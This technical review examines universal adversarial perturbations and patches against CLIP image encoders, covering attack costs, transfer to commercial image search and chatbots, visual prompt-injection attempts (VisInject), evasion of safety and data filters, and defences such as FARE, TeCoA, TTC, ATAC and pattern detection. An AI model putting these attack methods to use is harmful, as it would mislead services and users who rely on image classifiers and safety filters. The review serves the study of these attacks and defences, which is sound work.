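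The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary CLIP classifiers, because the researchers fine-tuned every encoder on infrared images, most likely synthetic ones made from MSCOCO photographs. Infrared images also have little texture and no colour, so a bold cold shape may influence the classifier more than a printed pattern does in a daylight photograph.

### The written label as a baseline

Writing a word on a sticker is a much easier way to fool CLIP than optimizing a patch, because it requires no surrogate encoder, training images or computing time. CLIP learned from web images that often contain text, and it can read some of that text. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers showed that a paper note with "iPod" written on it could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod.

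A label works like a targeted patch because it pulls the embedding towards the meaning of its word. Its effect therefore depends on the class list. A note that reads "iPod" should do the most damage when "iPod" or something similar is one of the classes, and less when the classes are dog breeds. An attacker who doesn't know the list could try a common word, but an untargeted patch has an advantage in principle because its objective doesn't include any class name. A label is also easier for a person to notice and understand than an abstract pattern, which may pass for decoration.

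Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues include a written label among the attacks they compare. This is a serious omission, particularly for AdvCLIP, because an attacker gains nothing by optimising the patch if a handwritten word lowers accuracy by more than 3% on encoders the attacker has never seen.

A fair comparison would give both stickers the same area. At 3% of a 224 × 224 image, a square label with a word such as "lighthouse" has only about four pixels of width per letter, which is barely legible. A 100 × 15 strip has the same area but gives each letter ten pixels of width. The experiment should therefore use the best shape for each sticker and test words both on and off the user's class list.

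## What does the attack cost, and which deployed systems are exposed?

Making a universal perturbation takes a few hours to a few days of computing, but applying it takes almost none, and anyone can download a finished one. In laboratory tests, these perturbations impaired chatbots built on CLIP encoders. One also fooled four commercial image search services and three commercial chatbots in a test on 100 images. For most other products that use CLIP, we can only infer exposure from tests on the encoders.

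### A million images

Disguising a million images with Su and Balogh's attack, at ten gradient steps per image, takes ten million gradient computations. X-Transfer computes a single pattern in one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, which takes 1.28 million gradient computations with one encoder per step. After that, the attacker only has to add the pattern to each image.

Huang and colleagues timed X-Transfer with their pool of 16 surrogate encoders. It took 0.3 GPU-days (about seven hours on one graphics processor) with one encoder at each step, 2.3 GPU-days with four, and 8.0 with all 16. The table scales these times up to estimate the GPU time the per-image attack would take.

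| | One encoder per step | All 16 encoders per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, each image attacked separately | 10 million | 160 million |
| Gradients, one universal pattern | 1.28 million | 20.5 million |
| Time, each image attacked separately (estimate) | 2.3 GPU-days | 62 GPU-days |
| Time, one universal pattern | 0.3 GPU-days | 8.0 GPU-days |

The estimates are a little high because X-Transfer also encodes the clean image at every step, while a per-image attack can encode it once and reuse the result.

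In both columns, the universal pattern takes less computation than attacking images individually once there are more than about 128,000 images. Someone with 100 photographs would do better to attack each one, which takes 1,000 gradients per encoder and tailors each perturbation to its photograph.

Computing costs are not much of a barrier to attacking CLIP, even without a universal pattern, which saves only a modest amount of money even over a million images. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, the per-image attack on a million images costs about $110 with one encoder and $3,000 with 16, compared with $14 and $380 for the universal pattern.

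The time saved per image matters more. A video has perhaps 30 frames per second, so attacking each frame separately, at 10 gradient computations per frame, would take 300 gradient computations per second. Adding a fixed pattern takes 150,528 additions per frame, which a phone can do. The attacker also doesn't need to see the images in advance, and could build the pattern into an app that alters every picture its users upload.

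These timings don't cover X-Transfer's strongest pattern. That pattern probably took more than 8 GPU-days, because it came from a pool of 64 encoders, including larger models, with 16 in use at each step.

### Patterns ready to download

Most attackers can skip the optimisation because Huang and colleagues have published their patterns, along with those from the earlier attacks they tested, in a collection called X-TransferBench. A user can load a pattern and apply it to a batch of images with three lines of code. The collection is meant for testing, and a developer can use it to check a CLIP-based product in an afternoon.

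The targeted patterns in the collection cover only the texts that Huang and colleagues chose. An attacker who wants CLIP to match every image to a text outside that set still has to optimise a new pattern.

A finished pattern can also reduce the number of queries that a query-based attack needs. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* tested this on an ImageNet classifier with the Sign Flip Attack, which uses only the labels the classifier returns. Starting from a universal pattern instead of from scratch cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, which would hardly stand out among a normal user's requests.

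### Chatbots built on CLIP encoders

Huang and colleagues applied their untargeted patterns to four open chatbots that accept images. They tested captioning on MSCOCO and Flickr30K, scored with CIDEr. They tested question answering on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and VizWiz, whose photographs and questions come from blind people. The table shows how much the pattern from the pool of 64 lowered each score at a budget of 12/255, as a share of the score on clean images.

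| Chatbot | Image encoder | MSCOCO captions | Flickr30K captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT4-v2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

A chatbot's encoder alone doesn't predict the damage. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-7B have the same encoder, but the pattern removed 53.3% of OpenFlamingo's caption score and 29.6% of LLaVA-7B's. BLIP2 and MiniGPT4-v2 also share an encoder and differ even more. The language model and the parts that connect it to the encoder must affect how much of the corruption reaches the answer. Input resolution may contribute to the gap between BLIP2 and MiniGPT4-v2, since Huang and colleagues had to stretch the pattern further for MiniGPT4-v2.

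Using many surrogate encoders strengthens the attack here too. With a single surrogate, the plain objective removed 18.9% of BLIP2's MSCOCO score and 9.4% of LLaVA-7B's. But on VizWiz, the pattern from the pool of 32 surrogates did slightly more damage to all four chatbots than the pattern from the largest pool, of 64.

Targeted patterns often lower caption scores more than untargeted ones do. Averaged over ten target texts, they removed 70.7% of OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on MSCOCO, 45.9% of LLaVA-7B's and 40.2% of MiniGPT4-v2's. BLIP2 was the exception, losing 52.2% to targeted patterns and more to untargeted ones. A likely reason for the usual result is that CIDEr scores are higher when a caption uses the words people use to describe the photograph. A caption about a shark contains few of those words if the photograph shows a river, while a vaguely wrong caption may still mention the river.

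### Commercial image search and chatbots

The broadest published test on live services used UnivIntruder, the universal targeted attack from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. The attack's only surrogate is a public ViT-B/32, and the attacker supplies the name of the target class, a list of other class names and some public images.

For each training image, let $d$ be the embedding of the perturbed image minus the embedding of the clean one. For each class name $j$, let $d_j$ be that name's text embedding minus the text embedding of the image's true label. UnivIntruder then minimises

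$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(d,\,d_{\text{target}})}}{e^{\cos(d,\,d_{\text{target}})}+\sum_{j} e^{\cos(d,\,d_j)}},$$

where the sum runs over the names other than the target. This is a softmax without CLIP's small temperature. With 999 other names it is nearly flat, so the loss mainly rewards the target's cosine for exceeding the average cosine of the others. A shift that brings the image closer to every name earns nothing.

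Removing the other names lowered the success rate on ImageNet classifiers by about 50 to 60 percentage points. Removing the random distortions described earlier reduced it to between 0.4% and 11.5%, depending on the type of classifier.

The optimisation takes 5,000 steps with 64 images each, or 320,000 gradient computations, a quarter as many as X-Transfer needs for its single pass through ImageNet. For the ImageNet attack, the experimenters took their training images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, after removing every class that also appears in ImageNet.

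To test the live services, the experimenters took 100 random ImageNet validation images, added a pattern targeted at "hen" with a budget of 16/255, and submitted each image by hand. They counted a search as a success if the results showed hens, objects that resemble hens (such as a plate with a hen-like pattern) or something closely related, such as another bird.

| Search service | Success rate |
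|---|---|
| Baidu | 84% |
| JD | 79% |
| Taobao | 68% |
| Google | 53% |

Under a stricter rule that counts only hens, UnivIntruder still succeeded more than 40% of the time on every service. Four earlier attacks scored between 6% and 23% on the same services under the broad rule, so accidental matches can't explain most of UnivIntruder's success. With only 100 images, chance could move Baidu's figure by about eight points either way.

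Counting any bird as a success also explains why the services look easier to fool than ordinary classifiers. At the same budget, UnivIntruder made "hen" the top label of ImageNet classifiers only 30.4% of the time on average, but put it among the top five 68.0% of the time. The any-bird rule is closer to the top-five measure.

For the chatbots, the experimenters asked for a concise classification of each image and sorted the answers into five groups:

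| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The hen and the real object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the hen described as an artificial layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the real object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The reported success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% are the sums of the first two rows. If success means that the hen replaces the real object, the rates are 52%, 34% and 16%. GPT-4o detected the hen about as often as the other models did, but its answers more often included the real object too or identified the hen as an overlay.

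The results show that a pattern made with CLIP can fool a commercial system whose design is secret, but not that these services use CLIP. The paper suggests that Baidu did worst because its classifier resembles CLIP, though the same attack also fools classifiers trained without any text.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, published in January 2026, describes a later attack called TarVRoM-Attack. It also trains one pattern to steer any image towards a chosen target. It combines several views of the target, including one focused on the part that gets the most attention, to make the target less noisy during training. It then matches only the pieces of the image that can plausibly be aligned with the target. Training starts from a pattern learned across many targets, so a new target needs only a few training images.

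The paper's abstract reports success rates 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than the strongest earlier universal attack, on images not used in training. These figures measure improvement over the earlier attack, not how often the new one works. Both models were well behind the state of the art when the paper came out. Nobody seems to have published a test of a universal perturbation on the leading commercial chatbots released in 2026.

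### Disrupting an answer and controlling it

A wrong answer is a very different threat from an answer the attacker wrote. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured both on the same answers. For each of seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number", they optimised an image that made several open chatbots produce the phrase in reply to any of 60 ordinary questions. This image looks nothing like a photograph, so they used AnyAttack, an existing network, to turn it into faint noise, which they added to seven photographs and screenshots with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

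They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each consisting of one answer to the clean image and one to the attacked image:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the change substantial or complete | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the target phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The answer contained the phrase itself | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

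The attack was 88 times as likely to change the wording as to insert anything the attacker wanted, or 62 times as likely if only substantial changes count. It almost always failed to insert its phrases, even though Liu and Lao tested it only on chatbots that had served as its surrogates, which should have made insertion easier.

The few successes depended on the image. The web address appeared when Qwen2.5-VL-3B transcribed a screenshot of computer code, where an address could plausibly appear. On a scanned shipping bill, the "card number" attack produced mentions of account numbers and bank names. Liu and Lao think the second step, AnyAttack, preserves the general topic of a phrase but loses its exact words.

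That explanation fits the other results. UnivIntruder often made chatbots report a hen, a single concept that an image encoder can represent. X-Transfer's targeted patterns produced captions about sharks and Godzilla, but these rarely repeated the target text. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap with BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words and gives an exact copy a score of 100. The four chatbots' average scores on MSCOCO were between 11 and 18. Huang and colleagues describe the captions as closely matching the target, which is too generous unless they mean only the subject.

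The gap is similar, though much smaller, for perturbations made separately for each image. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared earlier attacks on four open chatbots. FOA-Attack, one of these, succeeded 45.0% of the time when any sufficiently different answer counted and 15.4% of the time when the answer had to match a target. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the easiest to fool, with respective success rates of 77.2% and 28.3%.

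A zero-shot classifier is easier to control than these chatbot results suggest. It can only return a name from its list, so the attacker doesn't need to transmit a sentence and only has to move the image's embedding closer to one name's embedding than to any other's.

*VisInject* reports that its perturbations had no measurable effect on BLIP-2 in any of 2,205 pairs. This is hard to believe, because X-Transfer removed 64.1% of BLIP-2's caption score with a smaller perturbation budget. BLIP-2 accounts for a third of all pairs, so the overall figure of 66.4% averages almost 100% for the other three chatbots and 0% for BLIP-2.

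Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 discards the perturbation because it compresses each image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. X-Transfer's result counts against this, since its BLIP2 has the same kind of bottleneck. Liu and Lao also point out that their pipeline shrinks images from 448 × 448 to 224 × 224 pixels for BLIP-2, which averages every four pixels into one and could erase fine detail. But even harmless noise would normally change a few answers out of 2,205. A simpler explanation would be a fault in the test, such as answers that didn't depend on the image. Replacing the photographs with unrelated ones would check this.

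### Uses of CLIP that nobody has attacked this way

CLIP encoders are also used in systems that don't describe images. Immich, an open-source photo library, uses CLIP to let people search their pictures by description. The makers of LAION-400M, a public training dataset, used CLIP to discard web images that didn't match their captions. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a safety filter that compares the CLIP embedding of each generated picture with a list of forbidden concepts. Google's OWL-ViT adapts a CLIP-type encoder to locate objects that a user names in words.

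Nobody seems to have published a test of X-Transfer's patterns on these four systems. Judging by the encoder results, an untargeted pattern should make a photograph hard to find in a CLIP-based search and make a data filter reject a correctly captioned picture. A targeted pattern might get a picture with a false caption past the data filter.

The inference is weaker for OWL-ViT because its developers retrained the encoder for detection and because it uses separate outputs for different parts of the image instead of one embedding. X-Transfer's near-failure on SAM2, which also works with separate parts of an image, is a reason for caution.

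Exposure also depends on who would gain from the attack and whether they can alter the image. A person who runs Stable Diffusion at home has no need to attack the safety filter because they can switch it off. The filter matters on a company's server, but the generated image goes straight from the generator to the filter, so a user can't add a pattern. A filter that screens uploaded pictures is much more exposed, because the person who wants to evade it supplies the file.

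### What happens to the pattern after upload

The attacker has to change the image file before the encoder receives it, which is easy with search by image, marketplace listings, social media posts and chatbots. This is much harder with a security camera connected directly to a classifier, where the attacker needs a patch or access to the camera's software.

Most services also process an uploaded picture before classifying it. JPEG compression, for example, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. A brightness perturbation that consists only of the finest wave and reaches 12 levels has a strength of 48 on JPEG's scale. In the standard table for quality 50, the step for this wave is 99, so the perturbation is rounded away unless the photograph has detail of the same kind. At quality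 90 the step is 20, the strength rounds to 40, and about five sixths of the pattern survives. A coarse wave of the same strength with a step of 12 is unchanged even at quality 50.

JPEG compression should remove fine texture and spare coarse shapes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* offers some evidence that an optimised pattern can survive compression. The researchers compared each image's embedding before and after JPEG compression at quality 50, and did the same for blurring, colour changes, flips, perspective changes, and a combination of rotation, shifting and scaling. Embeddings of images with the pattern were about as stable as those of clean images, which suggests that the pattern still affected the embedding after processing. This evidence is indirect, because the paper gives no success rates for the processed images.

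The live tests are better evidence because the images went through whatever processing each service applies. UnivIntruder succeeded in those tests, so ordinary processing doesn't reliably stop a pattern trained to withstand distortions. X-Transfer doesn't train its patterns this way, and nobody seems to have measured its success rate after a known amount of compression or cropping.

Cropping an image to an object probably weakens the attack somewhat. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports that Google, Taobao and JD first locate an object in the image, while Baidu, which was the easiest to fool, classifies the whole image. When a service crops to the object, it keeps only part of the adversarial pattern and enlarges it, so the pattern no longer has the scale and position the attacker optimised it for. However, the services differ in many other ways, and the attack's success rate was only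 five points lower on JD than on Baidu.

An attacker who can predict how a service will shrink a photograph can largely compensate for it. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks the photograph until its shorter side matches the encoder's input size, then crops it to the central square. For a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, the attacker can stretch the 224 × 224 pattern over the central 3,000 × 3,000 pixels, so that each pixel of the pattern becomes a block about 13 pixels wide. JPEG preserves blocks of this size much better than fine texture, and shrinking the photograph returns the pattern to roughly its original form.

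## Which defences stop a universal perturbation?

Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on attacked images, prevents most of the damage from X-Transfer's perturbation at 12/255. But it makes CLIP less accurate on ordinary images, and it did nothing against X-Transfer's patch. Huang and colleagues made the perturbation without using the fine-tuned encoders, so an attacker who targets those encoders could do more damage.

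Other defences try to repair each incoming image or its embedding without changing the encoder. Their main tests use a separate perturbation for each image, so their effect on a universal one is uncertain. A defender can also learn to recognise a universal perturbation because, unlike per-image perturbations, it stays the same across images.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning repeats two steps. For each image in a batch, it computes a perturbation that disrupts the current encoder's output as much as possible. It then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that disruption. The two best-known versions for CLIP measure this disruption differently.

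TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses class names. It minimises the class-list loss from earlier on the attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\max_{\|\delta_b\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[-\log p_{y_b}(x_b+\delta_b)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the image encoder's weights and each image $x_b$ has its own perturbation $\delta_b$.

FARE, the method of *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new one to give an attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean image:

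$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\max_{\|\delta_b\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\theta(x_b+\delta_b)-f_{\text{orig}}(x_b)\big\|_2^2 .$$

TeCoA trains CLIP only to match each image to the right name on a list, so CLIP can lose any information that the list doesn't use. If the list uses "dog" for every breed, nothing in the loss preserves the difference between a beagle and a boxer. FARE penalises any change to CLIP's original embedding, so it should keep more of that embedding's information.

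Clean accuracy supports this. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, tested a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy on clean images from 16 other or overlapping datasets:

| Encoder | Fine-tuning images and budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
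|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 61.5% | 40.3% | 51.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet, 4/255 | 61.5% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 63.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |

Accuracy falls most on datasets that need fine distinctions. In Xing and colleagues' tests at 1/255, accuracy on Food101 fell from 83.9% to 30.0% with TeCoA and to 55.3% with FARE.

On TinyImageNet itself, clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.9% with TeCoA and 73.6% with FARE. TeCoA's gain makes sense because it was trained on that dataset's labels. FARE's gain is puzzling because FARE only trains the encoder to copy the original's embeddings, which shouldn't raise accuracy by 16 points. Xing and colleagues' version of FARE may therefore differ from the published one.

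### X-Transfer's patterns on hardened encoders

Huang and colleagues tested one FARE encoder and one TeCoA encoder, both hardened with a budget of 2/255. These are the average success rates over the usual eight datasets, next to those for the nine ordinary encoders and the pool of 64 surrogates:

| Pattern | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation capped at 12/255 | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
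| Perturbation with a Euclidean penalty | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The paper doesn't specify which pool produced the patterns in the test on hardened encoders, but the patch must have come from the pool of 64. It removed 89.8% of FARE's accuracy on STL10, while patches from the two smaller pools removed only 10.9% and 15.3% of accuracy even on ordinary encoders.

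The first row is a good result for the defence. The encoders kept most of their accuracy even though the pattern could be up to six times as large as the perturbations used in fine-tuning. FARE lost the least accuracy on STL10 (1.9%) and the most on the traffic signs (33.0%).

TeCoA did better than FARE even though X-Transfer attacks the embedding and FARE trains specifically to keep the embedding still. This is probably because TeCoA makes the encoder less sensitive overall. Xing and colleagues added random noise to clean images and measured how far the embeddings moved. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the movement by orders of magnitude, and FARE's encoder stayed more sensitive than TeCoA's. An encoder is hard to fool if small image changes barely move its embeddings, but those embeddings also lose details that separate one dish or car model from another.

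Success rates don't reflect this drop in clean accuracy because they are measured relative to each encoder's own clean accuracy. To estimate the accuracy a user would see, the next table applies Huang and colleagues' success rates to Nie and colleagues' clean accuracies. The two groups used different encoders, so the estimates are rough.

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked |
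|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64% | 23% | 48% | 45% | 56% | 55% |
| Food101 | 85% | 17% | 47% | 39% | 31% | 27% |
| SUN397 | 64% | 22% | 48% | 45% | 40% | 38% |
| STL10 | 98% | 42% | 92% | 90% | 91% | 90% |

On Food101, FARE lowers accuracy by 38 points on clean images and raises it by 22 on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than about 64% of the images. This break-even share is about 42% on ImageNet and 10% on STL10. For TeCoA on Food101, it is 85%. The trade-off is poor for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but it may be acceptable for a filter that screens uploads, where a few attacked images can matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

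Huang and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean patterns do better because the encoders were trained only against perturbations with a cap on each pixel. Size could explain the result just as well. The weakest Euclidean penalty would allow a pattern more than three times as long as the 12/255 cap does, and a much longer pattern would be a stronger attack. Repeating the test with the Euclidean pattern shrunk to the capped pattern's length would separate the two explanations.

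The patch result also provides little evidence about fine-tuning, because the patch may cover most of the image, and no encoder can classify a photograph that is hidden.

### What if the attacker has the hardened encoder?

X-Transfer used ordinary CLIP encoders as surrogates, so the test on hardened encoders measures how well patterns made for ordinary models transfer to them. It is much weaker evidence of how well the best universal pattern for a hardened encoder would work. The FARE and TeCoA weights are public, so an attacker could optimise a pattern against them directly.

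The available figures are consistent with a wide range of results for such an attack. An attacker with the FARE encoder could at least reuse the existing pattern, so 13.4% is a lower bound at 12/255. Per-image attacks suggest what the upper bound might be, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can always do at least as well as one who must use the same perturbation on every image.

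Xing and colleagues ran ten-step per-image attacks directly against their hardened encoders. With a budget of 4/255 in both the fine-tuning and the attack, TeCoA's average accuracy fell from 35.6% to 10.0%, a success rate of 72%. FARE's fell from 46.2% to 3.7%, a success rate of 92%. The upper limit on a universal perturbation's success rate is therefore high, even at a third of X-Transfer's budget. A universal perturbation would do less damage than these per-image attacks, but the results don't measure how much less.

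Nie and colleagues report a very different result. Under AutoAttack, a stronger per-image attack, at 4/255, their FARE encoder's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 48.0% to 45.9%. The encoders and fine-tuning images differ from Xing and colleagues', but the gap between the results is suspiciously large. In a weaker attack at 1/255, TeCoA's accuracy on aircraft photographs rose from 5.2% to 7.9%. An attack optimised against that encoder should almost never raise its accuracy. Nie and colleagues may have computed the perturbations on the original CLIP and reused them on the hardened encoders. If so, their figures are consistent with Huang and colleagues' on transfer, but don't measure resistance to a direct attack.

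None of these papers reports a universal pattern optimised against a hardened CLIP encoder. X-Transfer could make one with almost no changes. Its selection rule favours encoders that the current pattern fails to fool, so it would probably select FARE and TeCoA often if they were added to its pool. Adding only FARE and testing on TeCoA, or the reverse, would show whether hardened encoders share weaknesses.

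### Repairing the image when it arrives

Test-time defences don't require fine-tuning. They check whether each image looks suspicious and correct only those that do. The table shows average accuracy under per-image attacks at 4/255. In the two middle columns, the attacker has CLIP's weights but ignores the defence. The last column shows Su and Balogh's results on six datasets, using attacks designed around each defence.

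| Defence | Clean accuracy, without and with the defence | Attacked accuracy, without and with the defence | Attacker plans for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC (2025) | 61.5%, 56.0% | 0.1%, 20.6% | 1.3% |
| ATAC (2025) | 62.6%, 60.2% | 0.1%, 80.9% | 7.2% |
| Spectral rectification (2026) | 63.6%, 62.9% | 0.0%, 64.4% | not in the main tests |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because they differ in dataset, encoder and number of attack steps. None of the main tests includes a universal pattern. *Backdoor as Probe*, a test-time defence from September 2026, also defines the threat as a perturbation computed for each image.

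**Counterattacks.** TTC, from Xing and colleagues, attacks the suspicious image a second time. It rests on the observation that images attacked to maximise the classification loss are oddly stable, in that a little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. TTC works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves, as a fraction of its length.
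2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, change the image by up to 4/255 so that its embedding moves as far as possible from where it was. This takes two gradient steps, or five against stronger attacks.
4. Average the changes from all the steps, with most of the weight on the last. With two steps, the starting noise gets 2% of the weight, the first step 12% and the second 87%.

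Step 3 pushes the image away from its starting point without directing it toward any particular class. Xing and colleagues hope that this moves it out of the wrong class. The defence can also greatly reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet with five steps.

TTC can also be combined with fine-tuning. Against attacks at 1/255, adding it to FARE raised average accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, but adding it to TeCoA gained only 2.5 points. Xing and colleagues think TeCoA has made the encoder too insensitive for the counterattack to work.

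TTC seems fragile even when the attacker ignores it. In Nie and colleagues' tests with AutoAttack at 4/255, its accuracy was below 1% on every group of datasets. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include the counterattack in the optimisation, and the result in the table suggests that doing so removes nearly all the protection.

A universal pattern could pass the first check undetected. The odd stability arises when an optimiser pushes one particular image to a place where small changes matter little. X-Transfer optimises an average over more than a million images, so a given image may not end up in such a place, and TTC would then treat it as clean. Measuring the movement in step 1 on images with a published X-Transfer pattern would be an easy way to test this.

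**Correction with altered copies.** ATAC, from Su and Balogh, changes the embedding and leaves the pixels alone. It makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way, and computes how far each copy's embedding lies from the original's:

$$d_i = f(x_i)-f(x), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i .$$

(The paper prints $d_i$ with the opposite sign. That would push the embedding further away from the copies, so it is probably a misprint.)

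The five shifts should point in scattered directions for a clean image. For an attacked image, they should all point back towards the clean image's embedding, because flipping and rotating disrupt the perturbation. ATAC averages the cosine between each shift $d_i$ and the mean shift $\bar d$, and corrects the embedding only if this average exceeds 0.85. Five shifts of equal length would average 0.45 if they were perpendicular, and would need a typical cosine of about 0.65 with each other to reach 0.85. The corrected embedding is $f(x)+7\bar d$.

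ATAC's accuracy under attack overstates its robustness. On Country211 it reached 65.6% under attack, while undefended CLIP reaches 15.3% on clean images. An ordinary attack uses the correct label to push the image away from the right answer. ATAC detects that push and reverses it, so the attack in effect reveals the answer to the defence. Su and Balogh suspected this and tested it with attacks that use less information about the label. On six datasets, ATAC's accuracy fell from about 81% under the ordinary attack to 37.5% under one that only moves the embedding as far as possible from its clean position. Undefended CLIP scored 10.0% under the same attack.

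The 37.5% is the better guide here, since X-Transfer's untargeted objective uses no labels either. But the large correction could cause a new problem with a universal pattern. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the pattern adds the same shift $s$ to every embedding, and that flipping and rotating remove a share $r$ of it. If we ignore the effect on the photograph itself, the average correction is $\bar d=-rs$, and the corrected embedding is

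$$u+s-7rs = u+(1-7r)\,s .$$

If the copies lose a seventh of the shift, the correction cancels it exactly. If they lose half, the result is $u-2.5s$, so every image ends up shifted 2.5 times as far in the opposite direction. This overshoot does no harm against a label-based attack, because the opposite direction leads towards the right answer. With a universal pattern, it could give every class name a new and larger bonus or penalty. Su and Balogh found that the size of the correction hardly matters above 3, but they measured this on per-image attacks.

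ATAC took 18.4 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 20.7 for TTC and 3.6 for undefended CLIP. The more effective planned attack against ATAC triggers the correction and makes it lead to a wrong answer.

In **spectral rectification**, Nie and colleagues blur the image with a filter that removes fine texture, where perturbations tend to lie, and compare CLIP's embeddings before and after. A clean image's embedding changes little, so the cosine similarity stays high, but an attacked image loses much of its perturbation and its embedding changes abruptly.

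If the similarity is at least 0.85, the method returns the image unchanged. Otherwise it takes three gradient steps, with a total change of up to 4/255, to maximise

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{blurred}})\big)-\lambda\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The method keeps the version with the highest score. The second term is roughly TTC's idea of getting away from the suspect embedding. The first adds the destination that TTC lacks. Blurring alone does much worse, with 34.5% average accuracy at 1/255 against 58.1% for the full method, because the blur also destroys details that CLIP needs.

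Spectral rectification has the most encouraging results against attacks that don't use labels. Under one such attack on ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 0.1% for undefended CLIP, 10.2% with TTC and 49.7% with spectral rectification. It also raised LLaVA's captioning accuracy from 21.3% to 64.3% under a per-image attack at 16/255. It is fast on clean images, taking 4.2 milliseconds each compared with 3.4 for plain CLIP.

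Still, part of its success may come from the same leak as ATAC's. It averages 64.4% accuracy under the ordinary attack at 4/255, slightly higher than on clean images, but about 52% under AutoAttack.

The perturbation budget is another reason for caution. Nie and colleagues found that a perturbation confined to coarse shapes needs about 16/255 to do as much damage as fine texture does at 2/255. They conclude that attackers will prefer fine texture, which is right for budgets of 1/255 or 4/255. But X-Transfer has a budget of 12/255, and many of its patterns show recognisable buildings and lettering. Those coarse shapes would survive the blur. The similarity might then stay above 0.85, and even if it didn't, the blurred image used as the destination would still contain part of the pattern. A smooth patch would be even harder to blur away.

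### Recognising a pattern that never changes

Once the defender has a copy of a universal pattern, finding it in other uploads is a standard problem in signal processing.

Let $h$ be a filter that removes the smooth parts of an image and keeps the fine detail, so that large areas of sky or wall don't drown out the pattern. For a received image $x'$ and a known pattern $\delta$, the defender computes

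$$\text{score} = \frac{h(x')\cdot h(\delta)}{\|h(\delta)\|^2}.$$

The score is about 1 if the image contains the pattern and about 0 if it doesn't. If the filtered photograph and the filtered pattern have the same typical strength, and their 150,528 numbers are independent, chance would move the score by only about 0.003. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, but even with only one effectively independent number per hundred, chance would move the score by about 0.03, and a score of 1 would still be nearly 40 times larger. The score also estimates the pattern's strength, so an image with the pattern added at half strength would score about 0.5.

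Subtracting the pattern then restores the photograph almost perfectly, except in very bright and very dark areas, where clipping has already removed part of the pattern. For example, a red value of 250 could come back as 243. The defender needs to run the detector first, because subtracting $\delta$ from a clean image adds $-\delta$ to it, which could itself be an attack.

Checking an image against known patterns also takes little computation. Comparing it with 1,000 patterns takes about 150 million multiplications, while one pass through a small CLIP encoder takes billions. A service could screen for every pattern in X-TransferBench today. Huang and colleagues published the collection partly to help people design defences, but they report no test of a detector, and neither do the papers on test-time defences. JPEG compression, cropping and resizing would all weaken the match, and a test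 is needed to show by how much. Misalignment is a lesser problem because the attack also depends on the pattern reaching the encoder at roughly the right scale and position.

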